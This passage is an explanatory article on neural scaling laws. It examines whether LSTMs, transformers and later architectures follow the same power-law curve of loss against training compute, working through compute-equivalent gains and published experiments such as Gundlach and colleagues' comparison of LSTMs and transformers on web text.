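# Does one smooth curve link compute to performance across different AI algorithms?

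## What would it mean for the curve to be smooth across algorithms?

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates an AI model's error to the resources used to train it. Researchers have found such formulas for models of text, images, video and mathematics, and developers use them to plan their largest training runs, which they can usually afford only once. The best-known ones describe a single type of model, the transformer, which dates from 2017. Before that, the leading text models were long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. Within one type, more computation lowers error at a fairly predictable rate, but that rate may not carry over to another type. A forecaster who extends today's transformer curve by ten years assumes, often without saying so, that whatever replaces the transformer will follow the same curve or one a known distance below it.

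### Compute, loss and the power law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, a good estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words the model trains on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the six by counting, for each token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter in the forward pass, plus about twice as many operations in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. By this estimate, training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*).

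The error here is a language model's loss on text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 3 nats means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among e^3, or roughly 20, equally likely tokens. The number of equally likely tokens is the model's perplexity, so the loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

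No model can bring the loss down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the exact split. The expected loss equals the entropy of the next token given what came before it, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones. The entropy depends only on the data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call these two parts the irreducible and the reducible loss, and they found that a constant plus a power law describes the total well for images, video and mathematical problems:

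L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which L approaches as compute grows. A sets the height of the curve. It is the reducible loss at a budget of one FLOP, far below any real training run, so its value means little in isolation. The scaling exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows. The exponents for language are small. Kaplan and colleagues estimated about 0.05, in a fit that left out E. At 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11 percent of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute. At 0.10, ten times the compute removes 21 percent, and halving takes about a thousand times the compute.

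Moving E to the other side and taking logarithms turns the formula into

log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

which is the equation of a straight line. On axes where each step multiplies the quantity by ten, the reducible loss therefore falls along a line with slope −α, and A shifts the line up or down without tilting it. The total loss L does not behave this way. Plotted on the same axes it flattens as it nears E.

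All of this depends on E, which nobody observes directly. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate for language. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, settled on 1.9 nats for a standard collection of web text, and the earlier fits they list for broadly similar data range from 1.68 to 2.01. An estimate that is too low makes a straight line flatten toward the right, and one that is too high makes it bend down. Gundlach and colleagues report that their exponents hardly change when E varies within a reasonable range. But they compared small models at reducible losses of 2.5 to 3.4 nats, where an error of 0.2 is minor. At a reducible loss of 0.4, the same error is half the plotted value.

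Using one E to compare different types of model further assumes that they all have the same floor. This seems natural because the entropy of the data is the same for every model trained on the same text, split into the same tokens. To identify E with that entropy, though, Henighan and colleagues had to assume that an infinitely large transformer could model the data exactly. A design with some built-in limit might have a higher floor.

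### How an LSTM and a transformer process text

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, the cell state. At each step t it computes c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·z_t. The forget gate f_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory survives. The input gate i_t sets how much of the new content z_t, computed from the current token and the previous output, is added. A third gate controls how much of the memory passes into the output, which the network uses to predict the next token. Everything the model retains from earlier tokens has to fit in the cell state. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a revised LSTM, lists three weaknesses of the original. It has trouble replacing a stored value when it later finds a better one, its limited storage hurts its predictions of rare tokens, and it has to process text in order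 because each step needs the result of the one before.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the running memory. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for every token in the passage, and each position can draw on all earlier positions directly. The model computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it can draw on. It scores how well the query matches each key, uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The model stacks many such layers, six in the original encoder and six in the decoder. Because none of these steps registers word order, the model adds a code for its position to every token at the start.

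During training the whole passage is available, so a transformer can work on all positions at once, while the number of consecutive steps in an LSTM grows with the length n of the text. However, attention compares all pairs of positions, so the amount of computation it needs grows as n², according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Parallel work shortens the training run and makes it practical to spread the run over many chips, but it does not reduce the number of operations. Any advantage the transformer has on a plot of loss against FLOP therefore has to come from learning more per operation.

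### One family, all families, and the historical record

An algorithm family, such as LSTMs or transformers, is a group of training methods that share a basic design. Several kinds of plots show loss against compute for these families, and they look alike but mean different things.

The family frontier is the lowest loss that one family reaches at each amount of compute. Finding it takes many runs, because the same compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers of different sizes and, in one of their three methods, picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 values of compute. The frontier moves when training practice improves. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to enlarge the model, making it 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and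 colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and the same basic design reached lower losses for the same compute. A frontier is therefore the best result anyone has achieved with a family so far, and a family that few people have tuned will look worse than it is.

The envelope is the lowest loss that any known family reaches at each amount of compute. (Hoffmann and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the lower edge of their own transformer runs.) At every budget one takes the best frontier and ignores the rest:

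L_envelope(C) = minimum of L_1(C), L_2(C), L_3(C), …

Only compute varies along this curve. Knowledge stays fixed at today's level, as if someone with all of today's methods could choose any budget, including those of 2012.

The historical record is the best loss anyone had reached by each date, or by the time the largest run had reached a given size. Compute and knowledge grow together along it, so a fall in loss over ten years doesn't by itself show how much came from bigger compute budgets and how much from better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate the two by fitting a statistical model to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. The statistical model treats better algorithms as equivalent to steady exponential growth in the size of the language model and its training data. The paper also tests versions in which progress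 can change the scaling exponents instead. Those versions accounted for 88 to 91 percent of the variation in held-out results, against about 91 percent for the preferred version. Historical results alone therefore barely distinguish the two kinds of progress, which is a reason to run controlled experiments that train both families of algorithms on the same data.

### A worked example

Suppose an older family has a reducible loss of 10·C^(−0.05) and a newer one has a reducible loss of 100·C^(−0.10), with the same E. The numbers are invented, but the exponents are realistic. Setting the two equal gives C^0.05 = 10, so the curves cross at C = 10^20 FLOP, where both families have a reducible loss of 1.

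| Training compute (FLOP) | Older family, reducible loss | Newer family, reducible loss | Compute the newer family needs to match the older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.58 | 2.51 | 10^18 |
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10^20 |
| 10^22 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 10^21 |
| 10^24 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 10^22 |
| 10^28 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 10^24 |

The envelope follows the older family below 10^20 FLOP and the newer one above it. The two losses are equal at the crossing, so the envelope doesn't jump there, but it does have a kink, where its slope on logarithmic axes changes abruptly from −0.05 to −0.10. If the families share the same floor E, the envelope can only get steeper at a crossing, because the family that takes over has the higher loss before the crossing and the lower loss after it, so its line must fall faster. This need not hold if the floors differ, because a family with a lower floor can have the lower loss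 at large budgets even with a smaller exponent.

A kink of this kind may be hard to see. If many families each perform best over a short range of compute, the envelope bends slightly at each change of family and looks like a smooth curve that turns gently downward. Even a single family's frontier can be irregular. Kaplan and colleagues found a conspicuous lump in their transformer frontier near 10^15 FLOP, where two-layer networks overtook one-layer networks, and they left the one-layer networks out of the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in the transformer frontier at larger scales. A bend in a measured curve is therefore weak evidence of a change of family unless the experimenter knows which family produced which points.

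The historical record of the same two families can look quite different. Suppose nobody discovers the newer family until budgets reach 10^24 FLOP, by which point the older family has brought the reducible loss down to 0.63. Training the newer family with the same budget then lowers the best reducible loss to 0.40. Had the discovery come at 10^22, the loss would have dropped from 0.79 to 0.63. At 10^20 there would have been no drop, only a faster decline from then on, and at 10^16 a researcher who tried the newer family would have found it worse and might well have abandoned it. The jump is larger the further budgets have grown past the crossing by the time of the discovery. The record can therefore jump even when the envelope does not, and a lack of jumps does not show that the families share a slope.

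### How much compute is a better algorithm worth?

Researchers usually express one algorithm's advantage over another as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the better algorithm cuts the compute needed to match a given result. The older algorithm is called the reference algorithm. In the example at 10^24 FLOP, the newer family reaches the older one's loss of 0.63 with 10^22 FLOP, a gain of 100. But the older family would need 10^28 FLOP to reach the newer one's loss of 0.40, a gain of 10,000. Both gains are correct for the same two curves at the same budget.

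The literature contains both conventions. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted a common measure for techniques applied after the main training. They start from the improved model's performance with compute C, estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to match it, and report C′/C, which is 10,000 in the example. Gundlach and colleagues start from the old algorithm's performance with compute C. They define a function f such that the new algorithm matches that performance with compute C/f(C), which gives a gain of 100. The two measures agree if one fixes the performance level instead of the budget. At a reducible loss of 0.40, both are 10,000. A gain quoted without its budget, its performance level or its reference algorithm is hard to interpret.

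For two power laws with a shared E, some algebra gives the function in general. If the old family has coefficient A₁ and exponent α₁, and the new one A₂ and α₂, then

f(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₂) · C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

In the example this reduces to √C / 10^10, which is 0.01 at 10^16 FLOP, 1 at the crossing and 100 at 10^24. Compute drops out of the formula only if α₁ = α₂. The gain is then a constant, (A₁/A₂)^(1/α), and the conventions of Davidson and Gundlach coincide. With both exponents at 0.05, a family whose reducible loss is 10 percent lower everywhere has a gain of about 8, because the curves are so flat that even a small reduction in loss takes a large increase in compute.

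When the exponents differ, the gain is scale-dependent, meaning that it changes with the amount of compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, gives the example of an algorithm with a gain of 2x at 10^15 FLOP. If the gain is scale-independent, it is still 2x at 10^25 FLOP, and one test at any size is enough to measure it. If it is scale-dependent, it might be 1,000x at 10^25 FLOP, and only tests at many sizes could show this. Unequal exponents are the simplest cause of scale dependence, but any two curves that are not parallel will produce it. If the old family levels off above the loss in question, no amount of compute lets it catch up, and the gain is undefined.

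Scale dependence also means that growth in compute alone can show up as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace the gain in the example doubles every year, because it is proportional to the square root of compute, even though nobody in the example invents anything after the newer family. Someone measuring against the older family would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress, while measuring against the newer one would show none.

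### Same curve, parallel curves, different slopes

If two families both follow power laws above a common floor, an experiment that compares them over a range of compute has three possible outcomes.

Two designs may lie on the same curve, with equal A and equal α. The compute-equivalent gain is then 1 at every scale. Replacing one design with the other doesn't change the loss reached with a given amount of compute, though it may still affect speed, memory or cost. This is the strongest sense in which a single curve could link compute to performance. One clear gap between two well-tuned model families is enough to refute it.

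Parallel curves have the same exponent and different heights. The better family saves the same proportion of compute at every budget, so the frontiers never cross and the envelope is the lower line, with no kink. The record would still drop on the day of the discovery, but a test on small models could have predicted by how much. Forecasters who use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, assume something close to this case.

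If the slopes differ, the envelope has a kink wherever the frontiers cross, and small experiments can give the wrong answer even about which family is better. In the example, the newer family needs 100 times more compute than the older one at 10^16 FLOP but 100 times less at 10^24. Gundlach and colleagues report different slopes for LSTMs and transformers, with exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 respectively.

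Distinguishing parallel curves from curves with slightly different slopes requires a wide range of compute budgets. If two families have exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the ratio between their reducible losses changes by less than 5 percent over a hundredfold increase in compute, and imperfect tuning of one family could easily hide or imitate a change that small. Over a ten-billion-fold increase, the ratio changes by about 26 percent and the compute-equivalent gain changes by a factor of about 46.

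## Do LSTMs and transformers follow the same curve?

LSTMs and transformers probably don't follow the same curve, though the evidence is thinner than the fitted numbers make it look. Three teams have trained both on the same data at a range of sizes, and each found that the transformer's performance relative to the LSTM improved as the models grew. Two of the teams plotted loss against compute and found a steeper slope for the transformer. In a fourth comparison, a simplified LSTM had the steeper slope.

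### Text in 2020, speech in 2021

Kaplan and colleagues trained some LSTMs alongside the transformers in their 2020 study. Both kinds of model learned from the same web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. The paper plots their loss against the number of parameters, excluding the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors, and also breaks the loss down by position in the passage. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on early tokens. Further in, the LSTMs stopped improving, while the transformers' loss kept falling up to the last token, roughly as a power law in the position. The exponent was larger for larger transformers, so they gained more from each extra stretch of text.

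The overall loss is an average over all 1,024 positions, and the first hundred make up only about a tenth of it. An LSTM can therefore match a transformer on the opening of every passage and still have a much higher average loss. The size of the gap also depends on the length of the passages, which matters for the later experiments.

The comparison plots performance against parameter count, which makes it imperfect evidence about compute. An LSTM and a transformer both do about one multiplication per parameter for each token, so equal parameter counts mean roughly equal compute per token. But the models in this part of the paper trained until their loss had nearly stopped falling, long past the point where a larger model would have made better use of the same compute. The plotted points therefore don't show the best performance each family can reach with a given amount of compute. The choice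 of axis can also reverse a ranking. In the same paper, a recurrent transformer that reuses its parameters did slightly better than a standard transformer per parameter but slightly worse per operation.

The exponents in the paper's summary are all for transformers. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites the comparison between LSTMs and transformers as a case where transformers have the better exponent in model size. That may well be right, but it doesn't establish the slope against compute.

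Droppo and Elibol (2021) measured that slope for speech in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. At Amazon Alexa, they used 23,000 hours of voice commands recorded in people's homes. The models received the sound as 100 short frames a second, each a list of 64 numbers, and had to reproduce the latest frame and predict the nine after it. Droppo and Elibol first looked for a good ratio of width to depth for each design. The LSTMs did best when their width was 256 times their number of layers, and the transformers when it was 64 times, so a four-layer LSTM was 1,024 units wide and a four-layer transformer was 256. They then trained models of several sizes for 300,000 updates each, less than one pass through the data, and fitted a constant plus a power law to the lower edge of the training curves.

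As compute increased, the loss of both LSTMs and transformers approached the same floor of 0.306, which supports the assumption that the floor depends on the data rather than the architecture. The loss above the floor fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers. Halving it took 63.5 times the compute for an LSTM and 33.7 times for a transformer. The loss here measures the distance between predicted and actual sound, so the floor is not an entropy and the exponents can't be compared with those for text.

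The LSTMs were better at the smaller sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to become more efficient eventually if the trends continued. The curves would then cross, and a small experiment would be misleading about which architecture is better at large scale. The transformer's advantage grows slowly, however. If both curves have the same floor, its compute-equivalent gain grows as C^(1 − 0.167/0.197), or about C^0.15, so ten times the compute raises the gain by about 40 percent.

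Several things weaken the result. Droppo and Elibol describe one learning-rate schedule for all their models, but the best learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, usually differs between designs and sizes. They give no margin of error for either slope. A separate fit to fully trained models gave a floor of 0.316 instead of 0.306. They suspected the two values should be identical but their measurements were not precise enough to show it. Both slopes depend on which floor is subtracted.

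### The 2025 experiment on web text

Most of the current argument relies on an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, who compared LSTMs and transformers on language, with compute on the horizontal axis. They trained both on C4, a large public collection of web pages, using the same tokenizer and 128-token sequences. The transformers ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs from about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, so that every run would pass its most efficient point before it ended.

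The modern transformer has the components that most developers now use. The older version is meant to resemble the transformers of 2017, so it restores four earlier choices: the activation function in the feed-forward network, the normalisation that keeps values in a stable range, the encoding of word positions and the learning-rate schedule. The single-layer LSTM follows the recipe of Melis and colleagues (2017), who had tuned LSTMs carefully at about the time the transformer appeared. Gundlach and colleagues left out later revisions such as xLSTM, for which *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) provides separate fits.

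The study tuned learning rates separately for each family. At each of 11 widths, it tried eight rates in short runs, using 5 percent of the training data that Hoffmann's rule would prescribe. It fitted a parabola to the losses and took the lowest point as the best rate for that width. It then fitted a power law from model size to learning rate, which set the rate for the full runs. A fair comparison requires this separate tuning. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* warns that settings scaled wrongly with model size produce a worse scaling law, so it fits a separate recipe to every design it compares.

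Finally, they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats from the lowest losses at 10^16 FLOP and above, then fitted a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes.

| Model | Scaling exponent | Coefficient A | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 ± 0.001 | 39.7 | 0.980 |
| Older transformer | 0.089 ± 0.000 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 ± 0.000 | 86.2 | 0.999 |

R² is the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

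The two transformers have nearly the same slope. Undoing years of improvements to four components changed the exponent by 0.004, while switching from the LSTM to even the older transformer changed it by 0.022. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, also barely affected the slope. Gundlach and colleagues replaced the usual AdamW with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a high setting of momentum, which carries most of each update over into the next. In a test on a small model, SGD needed 1.67 times the compute to reach the same loss, but across model sizes the two lines were almost parallel. This measurement is rougher than the others because the SGD runs were less stable and their curve bends slightly near the start. In these experiments, changing parts of the transformer mostly shifted the level of the curve rather than its slope, unlike switching from the LSTM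 to a transformer.

### From two slopes to a gain

The fits can go straight into the formula for the compute-equivalent gain between two power laws with a shared floor. With the LSTM as the reference algorithm,

log₁₀ f(C) = log₁₀(39.7/86.2) / 0.093 + (1 − 0.067/0.093) · log₁₀ C

The first logarithm is −0.337, and dividing it by 0.093 gives −3.62. The bracket comes to 0.28. So

log₁₀ f(C) ≈ 0.28 · log₁₀ C − 3.62

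and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9.

| Compute spent on the LSTM (FLOP) | LSTM, reducible loss | Modern transformer, reducible loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5.34 | 5.33 | 1 |
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 2.80 | 7 |
| 10^17 | 2.88 | 2.26 | 14 |
| 10^19 | 2.12 | 1.47 | 50 |

Here C is the LSTM's budget. At 10^19 FLOP, a transformer could match the LSTM's loss of 2.12 with a fiftieth of the compute.

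The curves cross near 10^13 FLOP, but nobody has observed that crossing because it lies a thousandfold below the point where the fits begin. A power law may not hold that early in training, when the smallest model in the experiment would have seen only about a million tokens. The 10^19 row is also an extrapolation, above the fitted range.

The paper reports gains of 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4, 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5, and about 77 at 2017 compute levels. The coefficients in the table give about 6.8 and 25 at the first two losses, and the difference comes from rounding. The lines run from one FLOP up to 10^16 and beyond, so even a change in the third decimal of an exponent noticeably changes the gain. For example, lowering the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.0665, with everything else fixed, raises the gain at the first loss from 6.8 to about 9.

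The figures also changed between versions of the paper. Forethought's August 2026 discussion gives the corresponding gains as about 6, 28 and 91. The revised series starts higher and ends lower, so the gain grows more slowly with compute than in the earlier version. The direction of the result is the same, but the 2017 figure will probably shift again by a similar amount if someone repeats the work with different settings.

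### How much could tuning explain?

The main worry is that the runs cover a small and narrow range of compute. By the 6ND estimate, the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP and the largest transformer run about 2 × 10^17, roughly three million times less than Chinchilla. The fits start at 10^16 FLOP, so the LSTM slope is fitted over only about a factor of ten in compute.

Over that factor of ten, the fitted reducible loss falls from 3.36 to 2.88 nats for the LSTM and from 2.80 to 2.26 for the modern transformer. If the two curves were parallel, the LSTM would have reached about 2.71, so the difference in slope amounts to 0.17 nats at the largest LSTM. The slopes would be equal if better settings could lower the loss of the large LSTMs by that much without changing the loss of the small ones.

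Random variation alone is unlikely to produce an error of 0.17 nats, since Kaplan and colleagues put the differences between otherwise identical runs at 0.02 to 0.05 nats. A poor setting could easily produce one that large. Gundlach and colleagues tested dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, on an LSTM of width 64. The best loss was 6.5 with the dropout that the 2017 recipe recommends and 5.9 without it, a difference more than three times the size of the error. They left dropout off in the main runs, so their results already include this improvement.

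The narrow confidence intervals describe only how closely the points follow a line, given how these models were trained. They don't account for the chance that a better training recipe would have moved the points. Taken literally, the intervals would also mean that the 0.004 difference between the two transformers is real, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as negligible. They expect tuning, the irreducible loss and the choice of data to matter more than errors in the fit.

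One reason to suspect the LSTM's recipe is its depth. The transformers grew from 2 layers at a width of 32 to 16 layers at a width of 256, while the LSTM stayed at one layer. Gundlach and colleagues anticipated this objection and trained two-layer LSTMs with a separate learning-rate search. These did worse than the one-layer models at every scale and had a lower exponent. Droppo and Elibol had success with one layer for every 256 units of width, which also implies only one or two layers at these sizes. This evidence is a good answer to the objection within the measured range but a weaker one for extrapolation, because by the same rule a much larger LSTM should have many layers, and the slope of a one-layer series may not predict the slope of a series that gets deeper as it grows.

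A related problem is that the recurrent layer holds only a small share of these LSTMs' parameters. The tokenizer has 50,257 entries, so at a width of 384 the embedding table holds 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The table also accounts for most of the arithmetic, because the model multiplies its output by the whole table to score every possible next token. In the largest transformer, more than half of the parameters lie outside the table. Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of their counts because including them obscured the trend with model size in their transformers. In larger models, the table would take up a small share of both designs, and the slopes might be different from those measured here, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

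In passages of only 128 tokens, a larger share of the positions are early ones, where LSTMs do well. If the pattern that Kaplan and colleagues found holds here, longer passages would have widened the gap between the LSTM and the transformer. But the LSTM's settings, again inherited from 2017, pass the error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, so it gets no direct training in carrying information further. The transformer can use every earlier token in the passage. A longer window is one of the first things to try to improve the LSTM's performance.

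Choosing learning rates in trials that use 5 percent of the normal data could favour rates that are too high for the full runs. Kaplan and colleagues caution that the best rate depends on how long a run lasts, and that short runs may tolerate higher rates than long ones. This bias would affect all three families, but not necessarily equally.

The irreducible loss is a smaller concern. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted it separately for each family, within limits of 1.3 and 2.2 nats, they got values close to 1.9 for all three. Even if 1.9 is wrong, the gain would not change much. Recalculating the slopes between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP with an irreducible loss of 1.6 or 2.2 moves both exponents by about a tenth in the same direction. The growth of the gain depends on their ratio, which stays between 0.70 and 0.73. This argument would not apply if LSTMs had a higher irreducible loss than the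 other families, and the measured losses are too far above any plausible value to show much about whether they do.

Outside work supports the transformer's slope. Porian and colleagues (2024), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, used the same tokenizer on slightly different web text and found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. Hoffmann and colleagues had found 0.154 with another tokenizer and other data. That gap is larger than the one between the LSTM and the transformer in this experiment, so exponents are comparable only between families trained under the same conditions. There is hardly anything to check the LSTM's slope against, because Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs.

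They note that researchers needed years to work out how to scale transformers, and that LSTMs might need a similar effort, with wide searches for good settings at every size. Some undiscovered combination of settings, they acknowledge, could shrink the gaps they measured or even change how the gaps scale. They give the example of SGD, which researchers long considered unsuitable for transformers until Srećković and colleagues (2025) showed that with the right settings it comes close to Adam.

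We can estimate some of this uncertainty from the paper's sensitivity analysis, which varies the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. If we apply that variation to the formula above by changing the LSTM's exponent and holding its loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the gain at 10^19 FLOP ranges from 30 to 80 instead of being 50. The range widens further from the data and is very large at the compute budgets of 2023.

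Better tuning could more plausibly make the LSTM's curve parallel to the transformer's than make the two curves the same. To make them the same, it would have to remove about 0.6 nats at every size in the fitted range, on top of a correction of that size already made. This is hard to believe for the plain LSTM that researchers used before 2017. Parallel curves would require removing only the 0.17 nats at the top of the range, which is quite possible. The speech results make this less likely, since Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper slope for the transformer, with different data and with LSTMs that grew deeper as they grew wider. But the two experiments may share a bias, because by 2021 researchers had much more practice with large transformers than with large LSTMs. If this handicapped LSTMs more as they grew, the effect would look exactly like a lower exponent for the LSTM.

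### An LSTM cell inside a transformer's body

The contrary evidence comes from *The Languini Kitchen* (Stanić, Ashley and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark meant to let researchers with small budgets compare language models fairly. They trained two designs on about 158,000 books, in sequences of 512 tokens. One was a transformer based on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The other was the same network with only the attention step replaced by an LSTM cell, simplified so that most of it could run in parallel. In this "quasi-LSTM", the gates and the new content no longer depend on the previous output, only on the current token. Only the cell state update still has to happen in order, and it takes little compute.

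Stanić and colleagues measured performance as perplexity per byte of text, and compute mainly as hours on a particular graphics card, from 6 to 96. The transformer performed better at every budget, but the quasi-LSTM improved faster with more hours, and the fitted lines would meet at roughly 50,000 hours. When compute was measured in FLOP, perplexity fell by 0.134 for the quasi-LSTM and by 0.084 for the transformer each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. They conclude that the quasi-LSTM has the better scaling law and overtakes the transformer after about 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

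Their own tables don't support this. The largest quasi-LSTM run used 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP and reached a perplexity of 2.215, while a transformer reached a lower perplexity, 2.197, with 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP.

The difference in slope also shrinks when the two models are compared over similar compute ranges. The quasi-LSTM runs cover 0.24 to 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP and the transformer runs 0.77 to 11.9 × 10^18, and a curve that flattens as compute increases is steeper over its earlier part. Over fourfold ranges, the slopes are −0.105 for the quasi-LSTM (0.6 to 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP) and −0.084 for the transformer (0.77 to 3.1 × 10^18). Some of the remaining difference would appear even if the two had identical exponents. Under a power law, a given proportional increase in compute removes a fixed share of the reducible loss, so the model with more reducible loss drops faster in absolute terms. These slopes are not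 scaling exponents, and they don't show that the quasi-LSTM has the higher exponent.

Based on interpolation between its runs, the transformer needed about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match the best quasi-LSTM, a gain of roughly 2. The gain is again about 2 when the quasi-LSTM uses 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, if the transformer's line is extended slightly below its first point. The two curves therefore look parallel and close together. The formula from the Gundlach fits would give a gain of more than 30 at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

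The two experiments differ in many ways, including their data and sequence lengths. Stanić and colleagues also picked their best runs by hours rather than FLOP. But the most obvious difference is in the architecture around the LSTM cell. Gundlach and colleagues used one plain recurrent layer, as a researcher in 2012 might have. The quasi-LSTM that came within a factor of 2 had 12 layers, with the transformer's feed-forward networks, normalisation and residual connections, which pass each layer's input forward alongside its output. The LSTMs that beat small transformers on speech also had normalisation and residual connections. Part of the transformer's large gain over the plain LSTM may therefore be due to components that came with it and would also have helped a recurrent network. If so, the distance between the two curves, and perhaps how their slopes compare, depends on what counts as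 an LSTM.

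## Do newer language-model designs change the slope or only the level?

Most of the designs that compete with the transformer today have curves that differ from the transformer's far more in level than in slope. The plain LSTM is unusual in its slope, with an exponent of 0.067 against the transformer's 0.093 in the experiment by Gundlach and colleagues. Other designs have also scaled badly, but developers dropped most of them, and recent careful studies compare designs that had already done well at some size.

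### Growing the data instead of the compute

The idea that architecture affects only the level is older than the scaling laws for transformers. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) increased the amount of training data in steps and searched for the best model at each one. For language, they trained LSTMs with two and four layers, and recurrent highway networks, which pass the signal through several gated layers at every time step. The training sets ranged from 0.1 to 40 percent of a billion-word corpus. Loss fell as a power of the amount of data, and the exponent was 0.0656, to within 1 percent, for all the designs. The four-layer LSTM was about 1.5 percent worse than the two-layer one but improved at the same rate. Two speech recognisers with quite different structures also shared an exponent, 0.299. Changing the optimizer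 from SGD to Adam in a character-level model lowered the loss by about 5 percent and left the exponent almost the same (0.094 and 0.095).

All of these designs were recurrent, and both speech recognisers used LSTM layers, so the result is little evidence about the effect of replacing recurrence with attention. The method also favoured straight lines, because when large models were above the trend, Hestness and colleagues took it as a sign of poor settings and tuned further, which brought most of the points back to the line.

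The LSTM experiments varied data rather than compute, and equal exponents in data do not guarantee equal exponents in compute. If the best model size grows as D^s, where D is the amount of data, and compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, then compute grows as D^(1+s), and a data exponent β becomes β/(1+s) in compute. The best model size grew as D^0.69 for two-layer LSTMs and as D^0.78 for four-layer LSTMs, so their shared data exponent of 0.0656 would correspond to compute exponents of 0.0388 and 0.0369. This small difference does not appear in the data curves.

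Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, came closer to testing an LSTM against a transformer. They trained English-to-German translation models of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million sentence pairs. One was a standard transformer with an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Another kept the transformer encoder but had an LSTM decoder, and a third was a transformer with only a decoder. They fitted

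L(D) = a·(1/D + K)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions and K reflects the limited capacity of the model. A single exponent, p = 0.285, described all three designs well. While data is scarce, K hardly matters and the designs differ only in a, which is 1.969 for the transformer and 2.011 for the version with an LSTM decoder. The LSTM decoder then needs (2.011/1.969)^(1/0.285) times as much data to match the transformer, or about 8 percent more.

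With plentiful data, however, the loss levels off at a·K^p, which is about 0.87 for the transformer and 0.97 for the version with an LSTM decoder, so no amount of data would close the gap at this model size. Because model size was fixed, the experiment doesn't show the best loss for each amount of compute. Bansal and colleagues tuned the settings on a transformer, and they caution that their finding may not hold for very different architectures.

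### Designs that failed to keep up

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), by Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google, reported much larger differences. They trained over 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, covering the transformer and ten alternatives. Every model used the same training text and tokenizer and was trained for 524,288 updates. They fitted a straight line to each design's loss against the logarithm of FLOP. The standard transformer's loss fell by 0.54 for every tenfold increase in FLOP, faster than any other design's.

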